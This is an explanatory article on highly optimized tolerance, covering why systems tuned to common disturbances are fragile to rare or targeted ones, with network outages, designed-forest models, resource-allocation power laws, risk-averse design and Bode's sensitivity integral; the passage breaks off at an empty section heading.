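# Highly Optimized Tolerance: Why Systems Tuned to Common Disturbances Can Be Fragile to Rare or Deliberate Ones

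## What does "robust yet fragile" mean?

Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) is a theory of why systems tuned by design or evolution to withstand common disturbances can fail badly under others. Jean Carlson, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and John Doyle, a control theorist at the California Institute of Technology, set it out from 1998 on, with examples from engineering and biology. A computer network, one of their examples, keeps working through moderate swings in traffic or the loss of a router, the device that forwards data from one line to the next. But it is extremely sensitive to software bugs, as Carlson and Doyle noted in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1998).

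The ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, broke down in a related way on 27 October 1980. For several hours, almost none of its nodes could communicate reliably with any other. Nodes that engineers restarted by hand worked well until they rejoined the network, then failed again. Rosen (1981), in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols*, traced the trouble to a freak hardware fault that produced a faulty sequence of control messages. These messages spread from node to node and caused one process on each machine to use up resources that other processes needed. The network could have routed traffic around a dead node, but this fault spread through the routing updates it relied on to find other paths.

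A component that was still running also seems to have caused the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures nationwide for over four hours on 13 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026), which relayed other outlets' reports, newly installed routers at two sites had flooded the agency's network with connections. A spokesperson for their maker said the routers "did not fail". The FAA was still investigating whether the fault lay in the installation, the configuration or the equipment.

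### Robust against what?

It makes little sense to call either network simply robust or simply fragile. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define robustness as a statement with four blanks to fill in: a system, a property of that system, a set of perturbations, and a measure of how nearly the property stays the same. A perturbation is any change to the system's environment, parts or parameters. In symbols, let θ stand for the system as it is, f(θ) for the property, and Δ for the set of perturbations. The property is robust to Δ, within a tolerance ε, if

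|f(θ + δ) − f(θ)| ≤ ε for every δ in Δ.

A system is fragile when it fails this condition, and the same blanks must be filled in to call it fragile. It is robust yet fragile when it meets the condition for one stated set of perturbations and misses it by a wide margin for another. A weaker condition requires only that the change in f stay small on average, or for most δ drawn at random. A system can meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one, and much of the dispute over neural networks is about the difference between the two.

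Many familiar virtues of systems are particular kinds of robustness. Alderson and Doyle describe reliability as robustness to failing components and efficiency as robustness to scarce resources, so a very efficient system may well be unreliable.

The sets of perturbations that matter for HOT differ in how they relate to the hazard distribution, the probabilities that a design assumes for the disturbances it may meet.

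- Common perturbations have a high probability in the hazard distribution, and the design spends most of its protection on them. The loss of a single router is one.
- Rare perturbations are in the distribution too, but with a low probability, and a design with limited resources spends little on them.
- Unforeseen perturbations are missing from the distribution altogether. Flaws in the design itself usually belong here.
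- Targeted perturbations are ones that somebody, or some procedure, has picked for their effect. A fixed probability describes them badly, because an attacker who meets a defence can go elsewhere.

The Ariane 5 rocket shows that a system protected against a common hazard can still be vulnerable to an unforeseen one. It carried a backup flight computer, which is good protection against random hardware faults. But on its first flight, as Alderson and Doyle recount, a software error crashed the backup and then, moments later, the main computer. The error came from code left over from Ariane 4, which the rocket did not need during that phase of the flight.

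Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic for many websites, described a similar accident that happened on 18 November 2025. A change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot-management system uses. The oversized file went out to every machine in the network, where it exceeded a limit in the software and made it fail (quoted in Willison, 2025). Copying one file to every machine keeps them all up to date, but in this case it also gave them all the same fault.

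Directed perturbations need separate treatment because they can do serious damage even when they are no larger than harmless ones. In a scale-free network, a few nodes, called hubs, have very many links and hold the rest together. A node removed at random will almost always have few links, whereas an attacker removes a hub. Shargel, Sayama and colleagues (2003), in *Optimization of robustness and connectivity in complex networks*, describe such networks as robust to random failure and highly sensitive to directed attack. Both changes remove one node and differ only in how it is chosen. In what follows, a random perturbation is a change drawn without regard to its effect, and a directed perturbation is one that an attacker, an optimizer or a training procedure selects for its effect, whether or not anyone intends harm.

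Attacks can also be foreseen. Doyle and Csete (2011), in *Architecture, constraints, and behavior*, point out that the designers of TCP/IP, the internet's core protocols, wanted above all for the network to survive physical attacks on hardware. They assumed a fairly small network with trusted users. Today the hardware is more reliable than the software, the software is more trustworthy than the users, and the network is vast. The protocols still have the robustness their designers wanted, but the hazards have changed.

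Alderson and Doyle trace robust yet fragile behaviour mainly to automated control systems, which keep a system steady in normal operation but can do extreme damage "if they fail or are hijacked". Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 is a plausible instance. Kiến Thức's *Ba sự cố liên tiếp làm rung chuyển hạ tầng số Mỹ* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, relays the company's preliminary findings. A July patch had left a latent bug in the gateway servers. About 15 hours before the failure, Microsoft's Teams service began sharing those gateways with its email service, when about 14% of capacity was already missing. An automatic mechanism then moved users from failing servers to working ones. This helps when a single server fails, but with the whole system near its limit, it overloaded the remaining servers until more than 80% of them had stopped responding, in under two hours.

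Officials blamed that outage and several others in the same week on faulty updates and misconfigurations, and denied that there had been an attack. Marcus Rogers, a forensics researcher at Purdue, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that if a tiny human error can do this much damage, a targeted attacker should be able to do it even more easily. This is true of an attacker with the same access, who could repeat any accident and so do at least as much damage as the worst one. But attackers often lack that access, and a week of outages does not show that optimization made these systems fragile.

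### Four marks, and a demotion

Carlson and Doyle added the claim that optimization does produce such fragility. They sent a long paper to a physics journal in September 1998, posted a shorter preprint in December, and published in 1999 and 2000. All three list the same features: high performance and robustness under the uncertainties a system was designed for; hypersensitivity to design flaws and unanticipated perturbations; specialized, structured configurations that would almost never arise by chance; and power laws.

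The preprint illustrates the first three with a water pipe. In a straight, smooth pipe, the flow can stay orderly up to a Reynolds number of about 100,000, a measure that rises with the speed of the flow. In a rough, twisting pipe, it turns turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe therefore carries far more water for the same drop in pressure. But it is also hypersensitive to things that hardly matter in the rough one, such as slight roughness of the wall, vibration, or a trace of polymer in the water.

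Carlson and Doyle use this sensitivity as a test. A system is probably HOT if its behaviour changes radically when its parts are slightly rearranged or when random parts replace specialized ones. On its own, the test seems too easy to pass. Doyle and Csete note that the nine letters of "organized" have 362,880 possible orders, and only one is an English word. Shuffling the letters destroys the word, though nobody optimized it against any hazard. Nearly everything that works and has many parts is similarly sensitive to rearrangement. Showing that tuning caused a fragility requires a less tuned version of the same system that lacks the fragility. The preprint makes this comparison in its model of a forest with firebreaks, where a randomly planted forest lacks the designed forest's sensitivity. The comparison is much harder to make for a living cell or a trained neural network.

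Power laws, the last item on the list, concern the sizes of failures. A quantity follows a power law when the frequency of events falls as a fixed power of their size x:

p(x) ∝ x<sup>−α</sup>.

The chance of an event at least as large as x then falls as x<sup>−(α−1)</sup>. With α = 2, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, so if every event has at least size 1, one in a hundred reaches size 100. Under an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance of reaching 100 is about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>. The power law has a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are uncommon but still too likely to ignore.

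The theory began as an explanation of these tails. In the subtitle of *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999), Carlson and Doyle call it a mechanism for power laws in designed systems. Yet their preprint describes power laws as "the least consequential" of the four features, and their emphasis kept shifting. "Robustness and Power Laws" in the preprint's subtitle became "Robustness and Design" in the subtitle of their short journal paper, *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000). In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they call the structured interior and the robust yet fragile behaviour the most important features.

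There were good reasons for the demotion: power laws are hard to establish, and HOT was not the only theory that could produce them. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, explain that other heavy-tailed distributions look almost the same over a limited range of sizes, and that careful re-analysis has reclassified some reported power laws as log-normal or exponential distributions. They plot data for earthquakes, solar flares, wildfires and computer files, and none follows a power law over its whole range.

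### The rival account

The best-known alternative was self-organized criticality, which the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. Their standard model is a sandpile on a grid. Grains fall one at a time on random cells. When a cell holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Grains leave the pile only at its edge. Without outside adjustment, the pile drifts to a critical point, the boundary between two regimes of behaviour, where avalanches occur in all sizes and their frequencies roughly follow a power law.

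Both theories therefore predict occasional huge events, so it is hard to tell from data on the sizes of blackouts or fires which one is right. They disagree about almost everything else. The fine details of the parts matter enormously in a HOT system, because they were designed, but they stop mattering at a critical point, which is why physicists hope to learn about real systems from very simple models. In its simplest form, criticality occurs only at one particular density, while Carlson and Doyle find power laws over a range of densities above it. The theories also lead to different remedies. An engineer who believes in HOT will ask which hazards the designers assumed, but that question doesn't apply to the sandpile, which has no designer.

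### Weights, noise and fine-tuning

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets them. It begins from random values and lowers the loss, a measure of the network's error on a body of data. At each step a program computes the gradient, which records how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and then shifts all the weights a short way downhill:

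w ← w − η∇L(w),

where w is the list of weights, L the loss and η the size of the step. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. People use it to teach a model a new task, and it can also wear away behaviour that the original developers wanted to keep.

The length of a change to a model's weights is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual weights. If someone adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each of ten billion weights, the change has a length of about 0.001 × √10<sup>10</sup>, or 100. Fine-tuning instead produces a directed change, because it follows the gradient of the new loss, though usually nobody chooses that direction for its effect on the model's other behaviour. A fair comparison of the two holds the length equal, just as one compares removing a random node from a network with removing one hub.

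Even then, noise of length 100 is spread over ten billion independent directions, so it moves the weights by only about 0.001 along any single direction fixed in advance. A model might therefore tolerate the noise but still be ruined by a change of the same length along one of a few directions, whether or not anyone had trained it to tolerate noise. That kind of hidden fragility would not come from optimization.

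Control engineers met a version of this problem decades ago. Controllers that are optimal on average against additive noise alone can be, as Doyle and Csete put it, "arbitrarily fragile to other uncertainties". This discovery motivated robust control theory, which optimizes for the worst case. Good behaviour under noise therefore does not guarantee good behaviour under other perturbations, but this precedent does not show that tolerating noise requires fragility elsewhere. A neural network's weights might happen to be good at both. The questions for neural networks are whether a model's tolerance of random noise in its weights helps predict its response to a directed change of the same length, and whether training for that tolerance increases, decreases or does not affect its sensitivity to such a change.

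## How does guarding against common hazards leave rare disasters?

The designed forest in Carlson and Doyle's preprint is about the simplest system in which optimization visibly produces fragility. The forest is a square grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which is empty or holds a tree. A single spark lands somewhere on the grid. It does nothing on an empty site, but if it hits a tree, it starts a fire that spreads to the trees directly above, below, left and right, then to their neighbours, until the whole connected cluster has burnt. Carlson and Doyle warn that the model has at best a remote connection with managing real forests.

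The sparks follow a known distribution, which serves as the hazard distribution. The chance that a spark lands on site (i, j) is proportional to P(i)P(j), where

P(x) ∝ 2<sup>−[(m + x/32)/σ]²</sup>.

Carlson and Doyle made the probability of a spark follow the tail of a bell curve in each direction across the grid, with m = 1 and σ = 0.4 along one side and m = 0.5 and σ = 0.2 along the other. Sparks are most common in the top left corner and quickly become rarer away from it. A spark is roughly 10<sup>20</sup> times as likely to land there as in the opposite corner. Carlson and Doyle chose a bell curve because it is nothing like a power law, so any power law in the fire sizes has to come from the design.

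They score a forest by its yield, the share of the grid that still has trees after the spark:

Y = ρ − ⟨f⟩,

where ρ is the density, the fraction of sites with trees, and ⟨f⟩ is the fraction of the grid that burns on average, given where sparks tend to land. Planting more trees raises ρ, but it also joins clusters together and so raises ⟨f⟩.

### Two ways to plant a forest

In a random forest, every site has the same probability of containing a tree. At low densities, the trees form small, separate clusters, so hardly anything burns and the yield nearly equals the density. At the percolation threshold, a density of about 0.59 on a large square grid, a giant connected cluster first stretches across the grid. Above this threshold, the yield falls as the density rises. For a very large grid, the yield is Y = ρ − P<sub>∞</sub>², where ρ is the density and P<sub>∞</sub> is the chance that a given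 site belongs to the giant cluster. P<sub>∞</sub> is squared because a spark has that chance of landing in the giant cluster, and then burns that same fraction of the grid. At a density of 0.8, nearly every tree belongs to the giant cluster, so a spark has almost an 80% chance of burning almost 80% of the grid. The yield is then about 0.8 − 0.64, or 0.16.

Carlson and Doyle's other method starts from an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always on the site where it most improves the expected yield. Firebreaks appear without an explicit rule for them, because a tree that joins two patches can add more to the average fire than to the forest. Suppose an empty site separates two patches of 50 trees, and 1% of all sparks land in each patch. A tree on that site would make the forest one tree larger. But every spark in either patch would then burn an extra 50 trees, and 2% of sparks land in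 one or the other, so the average fire would also grow by 0.02 × 50, or one tree. The gain and the loss cancel (ignoring the small chance that the spark hits the new tree itself). Where sparks are more common than this, leaving the site empty gives a higher expected yield. Where only one spark in a million lands in each patch, joining them adds only a ten-thousandth of a tree to the average fire, so planting the tree raises the expected yield.

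A forest that grows in this way keeps gaining yield past the percolation threshold. On the 32 by 32 grid, its yield rises above 0.9 before it starts to fall, and in the limit of a very large grid, the peak yield approaches 1. The finished forest consists of compact patches with clear barriers around them. The patches are small where sparks are common and large where they are rare.

Reaching a HOT state takes little searching. With 90% of the grid planted, the procedure compares only about 100 sites for the next tree, while more than 10<sup>140</sup> arrangements have the same density. This is not a true global optimization, but it seems to come close to one, according to Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002). In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, they solved a continuous version of the forest analytically and compared the solution with simulations. In their journal paper, Carlson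 and Doyle also varied the amount of design by limiting how many candidate sites, D, the procedure compares before it plants each tree. With D = 1 the planting is random, but they found that even small amounts of design lead to HOT states. The PoCSverse's *System Robustness*, lecture slides from the University of Vermont, reproduces their maps of forests on a 64 by 64 grid for D = 1, 2, 64 and 4,096.

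The large patches result from what the designer knows about where sparks land. A designer who knew exactly where the next spark would land could leave that site empty and lose no trees to fire. One who knew only that every site was equally likely to be hit would do best with patches of equal size. Small and large patches appear together when some places are more likely to be hit than others and the designer knows which. Most fires are then small, because most sparks land among the small patches, but occasionally a spark lands where sparks are rare and burns a very large patch. Carlson and Doyle found that fire sizes have a power-law tail for this bell curve and a broad range of other spark distributions.

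So far, the design is working as intended. The average fire in the designed forest is much smaller than in a random forest near the threshold, even though the random forest has fewer trees to burn. The optimization takes occasional huge fires into account and allows them because they are expected to be so rare.

### What the designed forest cannot tolerate

Trouble starts when hazards differ from those the system was designed for. Carlson and Doyle considered a forest optimized for sparks that follow a bell curve, then exposed it to sparks that were equally likely to land anywhere. Large fires were rare under the expected sparks, but under the evenly spread ones the frequency of fires grows in proportion to their size, because a patch of 500 trees is ten times as likely to be hit as a patch of 50. The large patches had been safe only because sparks seldom fell there.

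The forest is also extremely sensitive to flaws in the firebreaks. A single tree in a barrier lets fire through to the patch on the other side. When the forest is close to its peak yield, most of the remaining empty sites belong to barriers, so even a tree that sprouts on a random empty site is likely to breach one. By the same calculation as before, a breach does the most harm where the barrier separates large patches that sparks often hit.

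In a random forest, the distribution of fire sizes does not depend on where sparks tend to land, because all parts of the forest are the same on average. Small changes to the planting do not alter the distribution either.

The two forests differ only in how their trees are arranged, so the designed forest's extra sensitivity must come from its design. Greater sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean a worse outcome, though. If sparks fall in a pattern the designer didn't expect, a designed forest could lose much of its yield and still keep more trees than a random one, which had little yield to lose. Unexpected sparks do harm because the barriers are in the wrong places for them, while a stray tree does harm because it lets fire cross a barrier, which would happen even if the designer had every probability right.

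### Dividing a fixed budget

The first of these sensitivities needs no forest. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, reduce it to a problem of probabilities, losses and resources. There are several kinds of event. Event i happens with probability p<sub>i</sub> and causes a loss l<sub>i</sub>. The designer can make this loss smaller by spending an amount r<sub>i</sub> of some resource on it, such as firebreaks, but the total R is fixed. The task is to minimize the expected loss

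J = Σ p<sub>i</sub> l<sub>i</sub>, with l<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub><sup>−β</sup> and Σ r<sub>i</sub> = R.

The exponent β describes how quickly the loss falls as protection increases. With β = 1, twice the protection halves the loss. (Doyle and Carlson's own loss function is (c/β)(r<sub>i</sub><sup>−β</sup> − 1), so that the loss reaches zero at r<sub>i</sub> = 1. The constants make no difference to how the designer should divide the budget.)

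Suppose that the designer moves a little protection from one event to another. The saving per unit on event i is p<sub>i</sub> times the rate at which its loss falls, which is βp<sub>i</sub>r<sub>i</sub><sup>−(1+β)</sup>. If this number were higher for one event than for another, moving some protection to the first would lower the total. At the optimum no such move can help, so the number must be the same for every event:

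β p<sub>i</sub> r<sub>i</sub><sup>−(1+β)</sup> = λ for all i.

Solving for r<sub>i</sub>, and scaling so that the whole budget is spent, gives

r<sub>i</sub> = R p<sub>i</sub><sup>1/(1+β)</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> p<sub>j</sub><sup>1/(1+β)</sup>.

Protection therefore rises with probability, but less than in proportion to it. Putting this back into l<sub>i</sub> = r<sub>i</sub><sup>−β</sup> shows that the loss is proportional to p<sub>i</sub><sup>−β/(1+β)</sup>. Turned round, this becomes

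p<sub>i</sub> ∝ l<sub>i</sub><sup>−(1+1/β)</sup>,

which is a power law. The larger the loss from an event, the less probable the event must be, because the designer allowed that loss to be large only on account of its low probability.

The same rule holds when the hazard varies smoothly from place to place. *Some results on a class of functional optimization problems* (2018) writes it as S(x) ∝ p(x)<sup>1/(γ+1)</sup>, where S(x) is the amount of resource at the point x. The parameter γ is the product of two exponents, one for how steeply the loss rises with the area an event affects and one for how steeply that area shrinks as resources increase. If large fires cause more loss than their area alone would suggest, γ is larger and the best allocation spreads resources more evenly.

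In the forest, β comes from geometry. Manning, Carlson and Doyle derive it in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes* by dividing a region in which every spot is equally likely to catch fire. On a line, doubling the number of cuts halves the length of each piece, so β = 1. On a surface, doubling the length of firebreak halves the width and height of each patch, so each fire burns a quarter as much area and β = 2. In general, β equals the number of dimensions.

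The power law depends on how hard it is to reduce losses, as well as on optimization. If the loss falls with the logarithm of the resource, which is the limit of Doyle and Carlson's loss function as β goes to 0, the best r<sub>i</sub> is proportional to p<sub>i</sub>, and probability falls exponentially with loss. This is the case in Claude Shannon's theory of data compression, where frequent symbols get short code words and rare symbols get long ones. An optimal code, like an optimal forest, concentrates its resources on common events, but it has no heavy tail.

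Even in the forest, the exponent of the power law depends on details. Newman and colleagues derived the same rule for patch size as Doyle and Carlson, but a different distribution of fires. In d dimensions, the chance of a fire of at least size l falls as l<sup>−1/d</sup> in Doyle and Carlson's model and as l<sup>−(1+1/d)</sup> in Newman and colleagues' model. On a surface, fires at least 100 times as large are therefore 10 times as rare in the first model and 1,000 times as rare in the second. Manning and colleagues attribute the difference to how plentiful barriers are. Where barriers are dense, patch sizes change almost smoothly from place to place, and the steeper law holds. Where they are sparse, which is where the largest fires occur, sizes jump from one patch to the next, and the shallower law holds provided that the data combine enough systems to fill the gaps between the jumps. Even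 if one of these versions fit records of real fires and web files well, the fit would be little help in finding which places are weak.

Manning and colleagues' model of a forest along a line shows how quickly the patches can grow. The density of sparks falls exponentially with distance from one end, and a spark lands at an average distance of 1. To make the solution simple, they count a patch's length as a cost whenever a spark lands in it or anywhere beyond it, which leaves the power laws for the smallest and largest fires unchanged. The best length for each patch then follows from the one before:

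l<sub>i+1</sub> = e<sup>l<sub>i</sub></sup> − 1.

If the first patch has length 0.5, the next five have lengths of about 0.65, 0.91, 1.49, 3.45 and 30.4. If the forest ends there, the average fire burns a length of about 0.83. But about one spark in 1,100 lands in the last patch, and the fire burns a length of more than 30.

### Five regions and eighteen units

A smaller example shows what happens when the probabilities are wrong. There are 18 units of protection to divide among five regions. With β = 1, the loss in a struck region is 1 divided by its protection. Exactly one region will be struck, and the probabilities for the five regions are 0.64, 0.25, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. The best protection is proportional to the square root of each probability, so the regions get 8, 5, 3, 1 and 1 units.

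| Region | Hazard probability | Protection | Loss if struck | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The expected loss is 0.18. A designer who ignored the probabilities and gave every region 3.6 units would lose 1/3.6, or about 0.278, wherever the hazard struck. Tuning the design to the hazards therefore removes about a third of the expected loss.

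Suppose that after the designer has divided the 18 units, all five regions become equally likely to be hit. The optimized design's expected loss is then the average of the five losses in the table, about 0.53. This is nearly three times what the designer expected and nearly twice the loss under equal protection, which is still 0.278. If an adversary chooses the region, the optimized design loses 1 and equal protection again loses 0.278. No division of 18 units can guarantee a smaller loss, since at least one region must have 3.6 units or fewer.

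The optimized design still has the lower expected loss unless the probabilities are badly wrong. If the first three regions keep their relative odds, the combined probability of regions 4 and 5 has to rise from 2% to about 14% before equal protection does better. An engineer with good records of past hazards might reasonably assume the estimates are not that far off, but one who expects an intelligent opponent has no such reason to trust them. A risk-averse designer would choose something between the two designs, accepting a somewhat higher expected loss to make the worst loss smaller.

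Doyle and Carlson draw the same lesson for their general model. Wrong probabilities lead to misplaced resources, which is most dangerous for events with small p<sub>i</sub>, and the resulting loss can be about as large as the largest event. In the example, an adversary inflicts the largest possible loss, which is 1.

The example does not reproduce the forest's other weakness, its sensitivity to flaws in the barriers. If region 1 loses one unit of protection, the expected loss rises by only 0.011 under the optimized design, compared with 0.068 under equal protection, because the optimized design has so much protection in the region where hazards are most common. A stray tree in a firebreak does more damage than a lost unit because a firebreak works only if it is complete, and the budget model has no such all-or-nothing defences. The model also assumes that protection spent on one event does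 nothing for the others. Shared defences, such as a fire engine that can drive to any region, would break this assumption and leave the regions where hazards are rare less exposed than the formula suggests.

Within the model, though, the weakest regions are the ones the designer thought least likely to be struck. With β = 1, a region's loss is proportional to 1/√p<sub>i</sub>. If the designer thinks one region is a hundred times less likely to be struck than another, it gets a tenth of the protection and suffers ten times the loss. The designer weights each loss by its probability, so a large loss in a region that is rarely struck hardly affects the total. Regions 4 and 5 each lose eight times as much as region 1 when struck, yet together they contribute only a ninth of the expected loss. Moving protection to them from region 1 would increase the expected loss as the designer calculates it.

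A hazard that the designer never thought of is the extreme case. Its assumed probability is zero, so it gets no protection. The formula then sets no limit on the damage, which in practice is limited only by how much there is to lose. An attacker who knows which hazards the designer considered unlikely can find the least protected places without a map of the defences.

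## Must robustness always be paid for with fragility?

The designed forest has huge fires because each burnt tree reduces its yield by the same amount, whether it burns alone or with half the forest. Newman and colleagues worked out what happens when the designer gives extra weight to avoiding large fires. Their approach has a precedent in gambling, where a gambler who always bets to maximize the total return is certain to be ruined eventually, while one who accepts a lower return can avoid ruin. They named the forest designed this way COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations".

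### A cheap way to avoid the largest fires

The cautious designer maximizes average utility instead of average yield. If a fire burns a fraction s of the forest, its utility is

u(s) = (1 − s)<sup>α</sup>/α.

With α = 1, the utility is the fraction of the forest that survives, and the design is the same as before. With a lower α, each further tree lost matters more when much of the forest has already burnt. The weight on the next tree is (1 − s)<sup>α−1</sup>, so with α = −3, a tree lost when half the forest is gone counts 16 times as much as the first. With α = −5, it counts 64 times as much. For any α below 0, the utility of losing everything is minus infinity.

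This changes where large patches are acceptable. In Newman and colleagues' plain design on a surface, the density of sparks in a patch of size s is proportional to s<sup>−3/2</sup>. In the cautious design, it is proportional to

s<sup>−3/2</sup>(1 − s)<sup>1−α</sup>.

The extra factor is close to 1 for small patches, so small fires follow the old power law, but for large patches it cuts off the law's tail. With α = −3, a patch covering half the forest is acceptable only where sparks are a sixteenth as dense as the old rule would allow. With α = −5, fires follow the old power law over only about a fifth of the range of sizes.

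The more cautious designs lose little yield. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, with sparks that follow a bell curve, Newman and colleagues found a mean yield of 0.904 for the plain design, 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5, so even the most cautious design loses less than 2%.

Shifting a little protection away from the optimum can noticeably reduce the worst loss while barely raising the expected loss, which is nearly flat around its minimum. The same thing happens in the earlier example of 18 units of protection and five regions. Suppose the designer minimizes the average of the squared loss, which gives large losses more weight. The best protection is then proportional to the cube root of each probability instead of the square root, so the regions get about 6.5, 4.8, 3.4, 1.6 and 1.6 units.

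| Design | Expected loss | Largest loss | Expected loss if all regions become equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain optimum | 0.180 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Risk-averse | 0.189 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Equal protection | 0.278 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The risk-averse design increases the expected loss by 5% and reduces the largest loss by 39%. Newman and colleagues warn that this trade-off could be worse than in their grid if firebreaks are expensive. They say the same of Doyle and Carlson's budget model, which the five-region example uses.

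Newman and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that a COLD forest would cope better with flaws in its firebreaks and with changes in where sparks land. Its largest patches are smaller, so a fire that starts in one, or that crosses a gap between two, has less to burn. The last column of the table is consistent with their conjecture about changed hazards, at least for one change in one small example.

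Their argument about flaws is less convincing. If the total length of firebreak is fixed, the designer can shrink the large patches only by enlarging some of the small ones, which lie where sparks are most common. A fire that crossed a gap between two of these enlarged patches would then do more damage than before. Caution also gives no protection against a hazard that the designer has left out, whatever the value of α.

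Still, the forest's exposure to huge fires is largely a design choice, because a designer with the same land and the same knowledge of sparks can remove most of that exposure by giving up a small part of the yield.

### A tradeoff that no design can avoid

Feedback control has a different kind of tradeoff. A feedback controller, such as a thermostat or an autopilot, measures what a system is doing, compares this with what it should be doing, and acts on the difference. Engineers analyse disturbances by frequency, from slow drifts to fast vibrations. At each frequency ω, the sensitivity |S(jω)| is the size of a disturbance's effect with feedback divided by its size without feedback. A sensitivity of 0.1 means feedback removes nine tenths of the effect, and a sensitivity of 2 means feedback doubles it.

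Feedback can make a disturbance worse because corrections take time. If the disturbance has reversed direction by the time the correction arrives, the correction adds to it.

Sensitivity also measures how close the system is to losing control. Let L be the loop gain, a complex number that records how a signal's size and timing change on one trip through the controller and the system. Then

S = 1/(1 + L).

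At L = −1, each correction sets off another of the same size, and the oscillation sustains itself. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) point out in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* that 1/|S| is the distance between L and this critical point. Where sensitivity is high, L is close to this point, so a small error in the engineer's model may make the real system unstable.

Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found that feedback cannot lower sensitivity at every frequency. In its modern form, his result is

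∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(p<sub>i</sub>).

The p<sub>i</sub> are the unstable poles of the loop, the rates at which deviations would grow without feedback; for p = 1, a deviation grows as e<sup>t</sup>. If there are no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero, so any reduction in the logarithm of sensitivity over one band of frequencies requires an equal increase elsewhere. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. With unstable poles, the increase must exceed the reduction.

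The result requires the system to be linear, so that doubling an input doubles the response, and its properties must not change with time. The system must also be stable once the feedback is running. Finally, L must fall off at high frequencies at least as fast as 1/ω², which in engineering terms means it has at least two more poles than zeros.

Suppose a controller cuts sensitivity to 0.1 over a band 1 rad/s wide (2π rad/s is one cycle per second) in a system that is stable on its own. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, so the controller has to make up an area of 2.3 at other frequencies. Spreading that area evenly over 10 rad/s gives a logarithm of 0.23, or a sensitivity of about 1.26, throughout that band. Confining it to 1 rad/s gives a sensitivity of 10. If the system also has one unstable pole at 1 rad/s, the area grows by π to about 5.44, and spreading it over 10 rad/s gives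 a sensitivity of about 1.72.

### Where the excess can go

If the excess in the stable system were spread over 100 rad/s, it would raise sensitivity to only 1.023. Engineers cannot make this increase as small as they like by spreading the excess over ever more frequencies, as Stein (2003), a control engineer at Honeywell, explains. Spreading it thinly and evenly requires the loop to respond very precisely over a wide range of frequencies, but real systems become unpredictable at high frequencies because structures bend, computers sample only so often and motors lag behind their commands. Stein calls the range over which engineers can rely on the response the available bandwidth, and the excess has to fit inside it.

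Balancing a stick on one's hand shows the effect. A stick of length ℓ, with its mass at the top, has an unstable pole at p = √(g/ℓ), where g is gravitational acceleration. If the available bandwidth is Ω, a person cannot keep the sensitivity below e<sup>πp/Ω</sup> across the whole bandwidth. Stein puts the human bandwidth at 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12.5 rad/s, the formula gives a sensitivity of about 2.2 for a stick 1 metre long. A stick a quarter as long falls twice as fast, which squares the sensitivity to about 4.8, and even a skilled person could not lower it without faster reactions.

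Engineers met the same limit in the X-29, a research airplane with forward-swept wings. In some conditions it had an unstable pole at 6 rad/s, so a small uncorrected error in pitch would have doubled in about an eighth of a second. Stein estimated its available bandwidth at 40 rad/s and calculated that its peak sensitivity could not be lower than about 1.75, which was too high to guarantee the military's standard safety margins. Several design teams had failed to find a controller that met them and had argued over why, and the airplane flew only under a special exemption.

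Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, rechecked the calculation with NASA's detailed models of the X-29. For one of these models, the integral was 3.05π in all three versions of the control loop that Grauer tested, as Bode's result requires for a pole at 3.05 rad/s. But the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s in the simplest version, 16 with the sensor and filters included, and 40 with a further stage that made the controller respond earlier. Stein had treated this bandwidth as a property of the hardware, but it depends partly on the controller, so the engineer has some control over how widely the fixed total can be spread. Grauer concluded that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set limits for a design.

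The total depends on the conditions. Emami-Naeini and de Roover give the example of L = (s + 1)/s², where s now stands for complex frequency. This loop has one more pole than it has zeros, and its integral is −π/2, so feedback removes more sensitivity than it adds. But a real loop would also have some lag, perhaps from a sensor. Even a very short lag adds another pole, which brings the integral back to zero by adding a little sensitivity over a wide range of high frequencies. *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* (2022) extends the result to systems that a ratio of polynomials cannot describe, and notes that the integral can be smaller if sensitivity behaves differently at high frequencies.

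The limit is stricter for systems with what engineers call a right-half-plane zero, whose first response to a command may be in the wrong direction. Emami-Naeini and de Roover explain that the integral for such a system gives very little weight to high frequencies, so spreading the excess there does not help, even in theory. The limit is especially severe when the zero is close to an unstable pole.

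### A fixed total need not mean fixed harm

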